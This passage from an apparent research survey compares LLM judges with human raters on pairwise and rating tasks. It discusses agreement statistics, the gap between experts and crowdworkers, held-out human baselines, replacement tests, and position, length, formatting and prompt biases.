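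For every pair, an annotator answered six questions: which version read more smoothly, made the advertisement easier to notice, kept the answer more useful, was more likely to earn a click, felt more trustworthy, and was better overall. Each question could be answered A, B or Tie. The whole set contains 18,576 human judgements. Each LLM judge received the same material, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the annotator's exactly, so guessing evenly among the three options would score 33%.

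| Judge | Advertisement marked as sponsored | Advertisement not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Eight large models, lowest to highest | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training on human choices | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The eight large models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. Combining their votes barely improved their agreement with the annotator. Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes, but these judges agreed with one another about 64% of the time, more often than any of them agreed with the annotator.

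Training improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model that started out worse than all eight large models. The researchers trained it on 80% of the conversations using direct preference optimization, which makes the answer people chose more probable and the other answers less so. On the remaining conversations, it beat every large model under both conditions, so the annotators' choices follow a pattern that the large models had not learned.

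Much of the improvement came from ties. On unmarked advertisements, the small model recognised 22% of the annotators' ties before training and 53% afterwards. GPT-5.4 recognised only 3%, even though its prompt included an instruction to answer "Tie" when uncertain. GPT-5.4 still scored higher than the trained model on overall preference with marked advertisements, at 55.1% compared with 53.6%.

Missed ties explain only part of the low scores. When annotators preferred one version of an unmarked pair, GPT-5.4 picked it 55% of the time if it was version A and 65% if it was version B. Both rates are far below the 84% it reached on MT-Bench, where human ties were also left out.

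The models also differed from people in their average preferences. People liked an unmarked advertisement best late in the answer and a marked one best after the answer. Seven of the eight judges preferred the advertisement after the answer in both cases, and most had much stronger preferences than people did. According to preference strengths fitted to the choices, people preferred a marked advertisement at the end to one at the start by about 2 to 1, while the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 15 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 had the same favourite position as people for marked advertisements, but using it to estimate how much users mind an early one would greatly exaggerate their dislike.

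A score of 50% is hard to interpret because each reference label is one person's answer, and the study doesn't report how often two annotators would agree on the same pair. Average placement preferences are stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between random halves of the data for overall preference, but averages can be stable even if individuals often disagree. The trained model scored 55.8%, so a judge can do better than the large models did on unmarked advertisements.

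### Agreement across twenty datasets

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the widest comparison, testing 11 models on 20 existing datasets with over 70,000 items. The collection is called JUDGE-BENCH, and is different from the similarly named test JudgeBench. The models mostly labeled or rated texts one at a time, so the results are only indirect evidence about choosing between two artifacts.

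GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 on labels. On ratings, its average rank correlation with people was 0.50, where 1 means the model and people ranked the items in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The results behind these averages vary greatly, as these examples from the ratings show. The last column gives the correlation between a single rater's ratings and the combined ratings of all raters.

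| What GPT-4o rated | GPT-4o and people | One rater and all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step solutions to maths problems | 0.82 | not available |
| Recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom dataset) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Chat replies (Topical Chat dataset) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies (Persona Chat dataset) | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o agreed with the raters' combined view more closely than a typical rater did on recipes, but much less closely on chat replies. Disagreement among people therefore can't fully explain its low scores on chat replies. Across the collection, all the models had trouble rating how engaging a text was.

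Models also struggled to match people's safety labels. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, worse than chance, on one dataset and 0.01 on a medical one. This was partly because models are trained to be careful with such material and often gave an explanation instead of a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these responses with randomly drawn labels, which pulls kappa towards zero.

These models are all from 2024 or earlier, and their individual scores are out of date. Based on the scores, Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgements on the particular task before using it, and that advice doesn't depend on the models' age. A user would have learned little about either the recipes or the chat replies from an average over 20 tasks.

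### Why do stronger models gain more when an answer is checkable?

Judges don't always do better on questions with a right answer. Only seven of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study had higher raw agreement on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. JudgeBench questions are difficult, and a judge that can't solve them has to rely on how convincing the answers look instead of working out which one is correct. As models get better at mathematics and programming, they can solve more of these questions, and agreement can approach 100% because the right answer is the same for every rater.

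In a small 2023 experiment, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt. Since GPT-4 wrote that solution itself, the improvement came from having something to check the answers against rather than from greater mathematical ability.

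A judge can't work out in the same way which of two stories readers will prefer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on pairs of texts where the choice is a matter of taste. The judges agreed with people 53.9% of the time on average, and the correlation between a model's reasoning ability and its performance on this task was only 0.08. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and human readers rated stories written by people. Kendall's tau between their ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. It was above 0.30 only for elaboration, which is closer to measurable qualities such as length and amount of detail.

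One reason may be that raters can notice the same qualities but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked 19 LLM judges which of two texts had more of a given attribute and which was better overall. When only stable answers were counted, every pair of judges agreed more often about the attributes than about overall preference. With a single reading, this held for only 95 of the 171 pairs. Seven human raters also agreed more about attributes than about overall preference, on 23 cases selected by the researchers. A reader who likes spare prose and one who likes rich description can agree about which text is more descriptive and then choose different texts. A model that was better at identifying such qualities would still need to know which kind of reader it was choosing for.

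Training a judge on people's choices can help it predict them. On the writing pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, reward models trained on preference data agreed with people 58.2% of the time on average, about four points more than general-purpose judges. The small model in *LLMAdBench* gained 10 points on marked advertisements and 19 on unmarked ones after such training. Both results suggest that examples of an audience's choices help a judge predict that audience's taste more than greater general ability does, although the reward models were still wrong on more than 40% of the writing pairs.

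The low scores may be due partly to how close the options are in quality, and not only to taste. The two versions in *LLMAdBench* contain the same answer, while many MT-Bench pairs compare a strong model with a very weak one. Within MT-Bench, agreement ranged from 70% to nearly 100% depending on how close the options were. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a test with pairs that people find equally hard to choose between, some decided by correctness and some by taste. None of these tests was designed that way.

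## Which people does the model agree with, and how far do people agree with each other?

A model can agree with one group of people and disagree with another about the same items. In Szymanski and colleagues' study of dietary advice, GPT-4 chose the same option as people without professional training on 80% of pairs and as dietitians on 64%. Anyone who reports that a model agrees with people therefore has to say which people, and how often those people agree with each other. The 64% may be good or poor, depending on how often one dietitian agrees with another.

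### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the MultiPref pairs on which each group was unanimous. Jha found that their labels differed on 23.6% when pairs that only one group called a tie were also counted as disagreements.

Expertise may not be the main reason for the 9.2% disagreement in MultiPref. Jha also compared the creators of MT-Bench with the experts they recruited, and these two groups chose opposite winners almost as often, on 8.5% of 246 unanimous pairs. MultiPref has only two experts per pair, so nobody can check how often another two experts would have contradicted them. Some of the 9.2% is probably ordinary variation between individuals.

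Jha then had three open models judge 2,500 of the MultiPref pairs in both orders. The agreement figures below allow ties as an answer and cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Verdicts reversed by an order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
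| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Jha had chosen in advance to use the results on all the pairs as the main measure. On that measure, the gaps were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the uncertainty range reached zero for two of the judges.

Jha first explained this lean by noise. Random errors weaken any measured preference, so a judge that makes fewer errors should lean more clearly towards the crowd. But the judge that reversed its verdicts most often had the strongest lean, and Jha withdrew the explanation. The evidence that judges lean more when they reverse more often isn't firm either, because on all the pairs the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, in the order of the table. Another possible cause is that developers train models on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha didn't know where the judges' training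 data came from and so couldn't test this.

### Why did the ranking stay the same?

The experts and crowdworkers still ranked the six models in the same order, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the win rates. Replacing the experts' choices with the crowdworkers' changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

Two neighbouring models in the ranking trade places only if the lower one gains enough on the higher one to close the gap. The standard deviation of these relative gains was 2.6 points, and the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimated that the two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of trading places, but they didn't.

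Jha's estimate of a 28% chance that any models trade places is too low as a guide to what a new group of raters would do, because that chance can't be lower than the chance for two particular models. The estimate comes from resampling the pairs while keeping the same raters, and from a separate calculation that assumes six models spaced evenly, 4 points apart. With the real gaps between models, that calculation gives roughly 60%.

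Longer rankings are less stable because more models fall within the same range. With 20 evenly spaced models, Jha estimates that the chance of a change in the ranking is above 99.9%. A developer who trains a model on the individual choices doesn't benefit from the cancellation, since each choice is a separate training example.

### One judge, two panels

The gap between groups can be much larger than in MultiPref. Narayanan used SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Scores from one model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' mean scores and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

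Across six versions of the model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, its correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the mean of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't scoring at random. But the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers agreed about something that didn't affect the experts' scores or the judge's.

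Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores on four criteria depended on the system that wrote the summary and how much on the article being summarised.

| Scores from | Variation explained by the system | Variation explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11–16% |
| Expected by chance | about 1% | about 6% |

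The experts and the judge consistently scored some systems higher than others, but the crowdworkers didn't, so the crowdworkers' scores are of little use for finding the best system. Knowing which article was summarized doesn't help either, because it is the same for both summaries being compared.

Most of the agreement among the crowdworkers remains unexplained. The article also accounts for too little of it, and Narayanan ruled out the length of the summaries. Crowdworkers did tend to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, but this wasn't enough to explain the gap.

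These results don't show that the experts were right. The experts scored the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores the second time, while the crowdworkers scored once and alone. Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the SummEval experts. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but −0.42 and −0.11 for fluency. Alpha between the crowdworkers and the experts was also negative for fluency, at −0.39.

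The prompt may have contributed to the judges' low scores, because it described a fluent summary as free of formatting problems and the SummEval summaries are all in lower case. Marking everything too low reduces alpha but not correlation, which may be why Narayanan's judge still had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts on fluency.

### What would a person score?

Researchers often combine a panel's answers into one label, measure how well a model agrees with it, and compare the result with the agreement between individual people. This comparison favors the model, because combining answers cancels out many individual errors and makes the label easier to agree with than one person's answer.

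Suppose that six people and a model each pick the better of two headlines 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Any two people agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. The majority of five people is right 94% of the time, so the model agrees with that majority on 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.06 ≈ 76% of pairs. Comparing 76% with 68% makes the model seem eight points better than people, although it is exactly as good. The sixth person would also agree with the majority of the other five on 76% of pairs.

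He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measure what that sixth person would score. They remove one rater, take the median of the others' scores for each artifact, and compare the removed rater's scores with these medians. They repeat this for every rater and calculate a single alpha from all the comparisons. This is the *held-out human baseline*. (The match isn't perfect, because the judge is compared with the whole panel and each person with a panel that is one rater smaller.)

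They applied the method to three existing datasets from software engineering. Three people had scored each code summary, six had scored each commit message (a programmer's note about a change to the code), and nine had scored each piece of code for readability. The judges were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, the best ones from the original studies. All the figures below are alphas.

| What people and the judge scored | One person with another | Held-out person with the other raters | Judge with the whole panel |
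|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java code summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of Python code summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| How well commit messages say what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| How well commit messages say why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the usual comparison, between the first and last columns of figures, the judge is ahead of people in the last two rows. Against the held-out baseline, the judge is behind in every row, and it was also behind on the conciseness and fluency of the code summaries. The shortfall on why the code changed is only 0.03, and the shortfall on readability could be due to chance. The correction makes less difference for the code summaries because removing one of three raters leaves only two.

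Newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.45 to 0.54 on what changed, above GPT-4's 0.41, but 0.60 to 0.64 on why, below GPT-4's 0.75. He and colleagues reused prompts from the original studies, and these prompts may not suit the newer models. Two systems scored above the baseline of 0.40 on readability, although neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. CodeVisionary, in which several AI agents score the code separately and then negotiate, reached 0.52, and SE-Jury, which combines the verdicts of several judging strategies, reached 0.46.

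These are scores rather than pairwise choices, but the same problem arises whenever a researcher compares a judge with a majority vote. Interpreting the 81.3% agreement in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, for example, requires knowing how often a fourth person matches the majority of the other three. Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by comparing both GPT-4 and people with individual raters.

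### How disputed items flatter a judge

Researchers sometimes separate the artifacts that people agree on from the ones they dispute. This selection alone can make a model judge look better than people on the disputed artifacts.

For example, Ana and Ben agree on 0% of the pairs of headlines on which they chose differently. A third chooser matches exactly one of them on each of these pairs, so its average agreement with them is 50%, even if it tosses a coin. This difference arises because only Ana's and Ben's choices determined which pairs to include.

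He and colleagues found a similar effect in the code summaries. Where all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the panel was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the held-out human baseline was close to 0. The model therefore seems better than people at judging difficult cases.

They then replaced the model with one of the human raters and counted summaries as disputed if the other two raters disagreed. The person beat the baseline from those two raters by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. Selecting disputed summaries alone can therefore produce a lead as large as the model's.

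Because each commit message had six raters, He and colleagues could also use three raters to select the disputed messages and the other three to measure agreement. For ratings of how well disputed messages explained why the code changed, GPT-4's alpha with the panel was 0.24 higher than the raters' alpha with each other. This lead fell to 0.06 against the held-out baseline and to 0.03 when separate raters selected the messages. GPT-4's lead was 0.07 when they compared it with individual raters, but the same raters had also selected the messages for that comparison.

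### When may a model replace a rater?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 artifacts or pairs. For pairwise choices, it works like this:

1. Leave out one rater. For each pair, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the model and the share who agree with the left-out rater.
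2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's result, because the model is cheaper. The model beats this rater if its own result is still higher by a statistically significant amount.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

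Suppose the model fits the remaining raters better on 20 of 100 pairs, the left-out rater fits better on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the model scores 75% and the rater 80%. With an allowance of 20 points, the model has to beat 60%, and its 15-point lead is statistically significant. With an allowance of 10 points, it has to beat 70%, and a 5-point lead could easily be chance. A model can therefore "beat" a slightly better rater if the allowance is large enough.

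Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more and are usually more reliable. The drawback is that a model gets the most leeway when it replaces the people whose judgement is most valuable. The models they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 30 points, and failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 5.

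With a basic prompt and the recommended allowances, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on eight of ten datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the remaining raters at least as well as the left-out rater did on 77% of pairs, but it beat none of the three raters. The MT-Bench test used only 120 pairs with about two raters each, so leaving one out usually left only one person for comparison. GPT-4o's failure is therefore weak evidence about how it compares with a larger panel.

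### What does a pass depend on?

A model can pass because the raters are poor, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agree with one another. A model can also pass by giving the most common answer. The SummEval experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion, although its scores across all four criteria correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. A program that always answered 5 would pass too. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare answers more weight to prevent this.

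They also prove that a model that always gives the majority's choice gets a perfect result in step 2. This makes sense for a researcher who wants one label per pair, but such a model ignores the minority, so passing step 2 doesn't show that a model is a good proxy for a varied audience.

The rule also needs each rater to judge many of the same items. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only 10 pairs each, too few to test the model against each person. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all three people who proposed the original rule, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three people's ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's rating, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by less than 10%, with a margin for sampling error. For example, if alpha among people is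 0.60, it must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

This checks whether a model can replace one of three raters. It doesn't show that a model can replace all three, because three people's errors partly cancel out and a single model's don't.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 (47%) when the best prompt was used for each combination. The result depended mainly on the task. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. On MultiPref, agreement among people, measured by alpha, was 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while replacing one with GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

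Omar and colleagues used one image-labelling dataset with known correct answers to check whether the test picked out good raters. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is less useful for matters of taste. In the datasets of people's preferences among generated images, videos and speech, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. When people agree this little, replacing one of them has almost no effect, and in simulations even random answers began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2, which rules out all of these datasets.

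A model can pass with a whole panel of raters but fail with some groups within it. Omar and colleagues used a dataset of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with the whole panel, but only Gemma-3-12B passed with every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed with the Latinx raters.

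## Which features of an artifact sway models and people differently?

The clearest difference is in formatting. When five models compared the same answer in plain prose and with headings, bullet points and bold type, four of them chose the formatted version in 73 to 97% of pairs. Two people chose it in 57%. Models' choices also depend on the order of the options, padding, repeated text and the wording of the prompt, but researchers have rarely tested people on the same changes, which may sway them just as much.

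Some of this evidence comes from *interventions*, in which researchers change one feature of an artifact or prompt and leave the rest alone. If the choices then change, that feature is the cause. Other evidence is correlational. If longer answers win more often, the reason may be their length, or it may be that they contain more of what the reader wanted.

### Position

Norman and colleagues showed 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how much one position's share of wins differed from one half. A judge that ignores order scores 0. Scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, but some other large models released in the same months did worse, including GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094).

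Order can change verdicts even when the score is near 0, because reversals towards the first answer and towards the second cancel out. Among the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues checked for reversals, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%. Judges may fall back on position when they can't identify the right answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which get more than 95% of the JudgeBench pairs right, reversed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench.

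Measured position bias also depends on the test. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of identical answers, found a position bias of at most 0.04 and called it negligible. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.125 in Norman and colleagues' audit. Identical answers are an easy test because a judge that may call a tie has an obvious reason to do so. On real MT-Bench pairs, order still affected the judges' verdicts. GPT-4o called 14 ties when it judged 400 pairs once. The count rose to 83 when Soumik ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

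That rule can also make verdicts less accurate. On LLMBar, a test that pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, it cut GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 73% to 62% by turning correct verdicts into ties.

Early studies mostly found that judges favour the first option, but several recent judges favour the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of news summaries in both orders, and its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times for only one. But its position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041. Most of the eight large judges in *LLMAdBench* also favoured the second version, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first and GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference.

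The prompt's layout may explain why the direction varies. Zarei and colleagues asked four judges to compare two summaries of a news article, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, verdicts that followed position favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek V3.1 favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first when the article came last, and the first summary 52 times as often as the second when the article came first. Position bias therefore depends partly on the prompt's layout, so the bias measured with one layout is a poor guide to the bias with another.

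Zarei and colleagues also think that judges choose by position when they detect little difference in quality. Letting the judge answer "equal" and making it compare the summaries criterion by criterion reduced order effects by 44 to 65%, which fits this explanation. But the pairs on which judges changed their choice when the order was swapped were only slightly more similar in wording than other pairs. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because summaries with similar wording can still differ in quality.

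These figures describe only models, but people can have the same habit. One of Soumik's three volunteers chose "Response 1" on all 30 pairs, and Soumik excluded that person's answers. Studies that remove such raters but keep model judges that do the same will exaggerate the difference between people and models.

### Do models still prefer longer answers?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of comparable quality, according to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026). This helped wordy chatbots on leaderboards. Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 version of a popular chatbot test, therefore adjusts win rates for length after judging.

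Length bias seems to have vanished in Norman and colleagues' audit. For each of the 21 judges, they correlated the difference in length with the verdict, and no correlation was above 0.011. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially, though they tested only one prompt.

The bias probably doesn't show up in this correlation. Soumik tested five of the same models by changing the length of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short answers, then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. In the table, net preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

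| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench | Net preference for the longer answer with the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Three models with almost no correlation clearly preferred padding. With 50 pairs, the small negative figures for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. (Sixteen of the expansions came out shorter than the originals, so Soumik scored every pair by actual length.)

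People's votes on MT-Bench are another reason to doubt the near-zero correlations. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that annotators chose the longer response in about 70% of usable comparisons. A judge that matches 85% of such votes must choose the longer response at least 55% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated to length, it will do so 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of the time, which should produce a visible correlation. Zarei and colleagues' judges chose the longer summary 74% of the time when length was uncontrolled, and the correlation was about 0.25. The near-zero values may therefore come from how Norman and colleagues calculated the measure, although they and Bellibatlu and colleagues may not have used exactly the same MT-Bench votes.

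*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures whether a judge favors longer answers more than people do, which even a well-calculated correlation doesn't show. It takes the judge's accuracy when people prefer the longer answer and subtracts its accuracy when they prefer the shorter one. The judge in the example above is right 85% of the time in both cases, so it scores 0 even though it usually picks the longer answer. A judge that always picks the longer answer would match 70% of the votes but score 100 points, the maximum.

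People and models both tend to choose longer answers, at least on MT-Bench, and they may have good reasons to. When Soumik cut detailed answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges chose the complete version in 88 to 100% of pairs. It is unclear whether people would also choose a padded answer with no extra facts, because Soumik's volunteers judged only the formatting pairs.

Zarei and colleagues tried to remove the effect of length by having the summarising models rewrite each summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, but the longer summary still won 57% of the time. One extra word is unlikely to sway a judge through length alone, so the remaining effect probably comes from content, such as an extra detail.

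Some newer models have the opposite bias, against verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct answer over an incorrect one 50% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose. For a newer model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the figures were 81% and 56%. The other three newer models also did worse when the correct answer was verbose. A correction that assumes every model is biased towards length would make these models worse.

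The prompt can also change a model's preference for longer answers. When Soumik told GPT-4o to reason step by step before giving its verdict, its net preference for the longer answer rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A model's length bias measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave with another.

### Formatting

Soumik's formatting test used 50 answers, each presented with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Each pair appeared in both orders. For 30 pairs, two people also chose which version they would rather read and use.

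| Chooser | Share of pairs on which the markdown version won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| First person | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Second person | 50% |

Because only the formatting differed, it must have caused the models' preference. The comparison with people is less certain. Soumik was one of the two people, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. Their combined rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which puts Llama's 73% barely outside the margin and the Gemini models and Claude well outside. People also saw real headings and bullets, while the models read the symbols that produce them.

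The preference for markdown was strongest on technical and factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time on maths questions. On creative writing, Claude was neutral and GPT-4o preferred prose. Lists and headings can make a technical answer easier to follow, so part of the preference may be reasonable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference but did not remove it. Claude's net preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49.

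### Repetition after the answer

Some models fail to stop once they have answered, and repeat the last sentence or the whole question and answer. Remeli and Hardt call this *echo*. They noticed that answers with echo lost more often, but these answers were also more often wrong, so the repetition itself might have had no effect.

Researchers took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and added three more copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each pair. OpenAI's o3 then judged the pairs. When both answers were correct or both were wrong, o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time without the repetition, 29% when the first answer had it, and 81% when the second answer had it.

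When only one answer was correct, the repetition had no clear effect. Moving it from one answer to the other made a difference of 7 points, compared with 52 points on the other pairs. The uncertainty range for the 7 points runs from a 21-point penalty to a 6-point advantage, so a moderate penalty is still possible. But the result suggests that o3 relied mostly on correctness when it could, and used repetition to choose between answers that were both right or both wrong.

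Repeated text made the answer longer but also made it lose, so the preference for longer answers doesn't extend to every kind of extra text. People probably don't differ from models here, since most readers would presumably also prefer an answer that stops instead of repeating itself, but Remeli and Hardt didn't test this.

Features like these may decide many close pairs without changing which model wins overall. When Remeli and Hardt adjusted their rankings for answer length, headings, bold type and lists, the order of the models hardly changed. Penalising echo may even improve a ranking, since a judge that does so will often favour the more accurate model.

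### How much do the prompt's wording and format matter?

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether 25 judges give the same verdict when only the wording of an instruction changes. One pair of wordings was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Their 880 items cover four tasks. Two are pairwise comparisons, where the judge picks the more relevant of two passages or the better of two MT-Bench responses. In the other two, the judge decides whether a statement is true or rates a summary's coherence from 1 to 5.

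To allow for random changes, they also repeated each prompt, and they define the effect of rewording as

agreement between two wordings − agreement between identical prompts.

Llama 3.3 70B gave the same coherence rating on 99.2% of repeats but only 77.2% of rewordings.

| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
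| Choose the better response | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

The team treated a loss of 2 points as the smallest that matters in practice. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so seven judges from the same company aren't seven independent pieces of evidence. Once the analysis allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points. Rewording changes some verdicts when judges choose between two artifacts, but how much this matters in practice is uncertain.

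Much of the loss on coherence comes from the answer format. When the team counted ratings of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. A five-point scale gives a judge more room for small changes, and most changes were of a single point. Format can also affect pairwise choices. In Jha's test, changing the required answer format altered more than half of one judge's verdicts.

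The software used to run a model can affect its answers more than the wording of the prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. When the model judged coherence, its agreement with itself on identical prompts fell from 99.8% when run directly to 68.4% in the agent program. Rewording the prompts also seemed to reduce agreement less in the agent program, but only because agreement was already lower there.

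Soumik's results show that the prompt affects both a judge's stability and how often it agrees with people. On 400 MT-Bench votes, with ties counted, Claude Sonnet 4 matched people 58.0% of the time with a basic prompt and 65.2% when it had to reason step by step first. Adding scoring criteria and an order swap raised this to 69.5%. The same changes shifted agreement by less than one percentage point for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

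Part of Claude's improvement with step-by-step reasoning came from calling fewer ties. It called 98 with the basic prompt and 14 with step-by-step reasoning. People called 97, but apparently often on different pairs from Claude's 98. A judge can therefore call about as many ties as people do and still be poor at recognising which pairs people find equal.

### What do people and models look for in a report?

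*DSArena* compares people and models on much longer artifacts. A user uploads a dataset with a question, two AI agents each analyse it, and the user chooses between the complete reports without knowing which models wrote them. The platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Three LLM judges then compared the reports in 500 of the pairs and disagreed with the user on about a third of them.

The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with more of a given feature. The last column gives people's choices across all votes, including pairs the judges never saw.

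| Chosen report | People, 500 pairs | Average of three judges, same pairs | People, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has more figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
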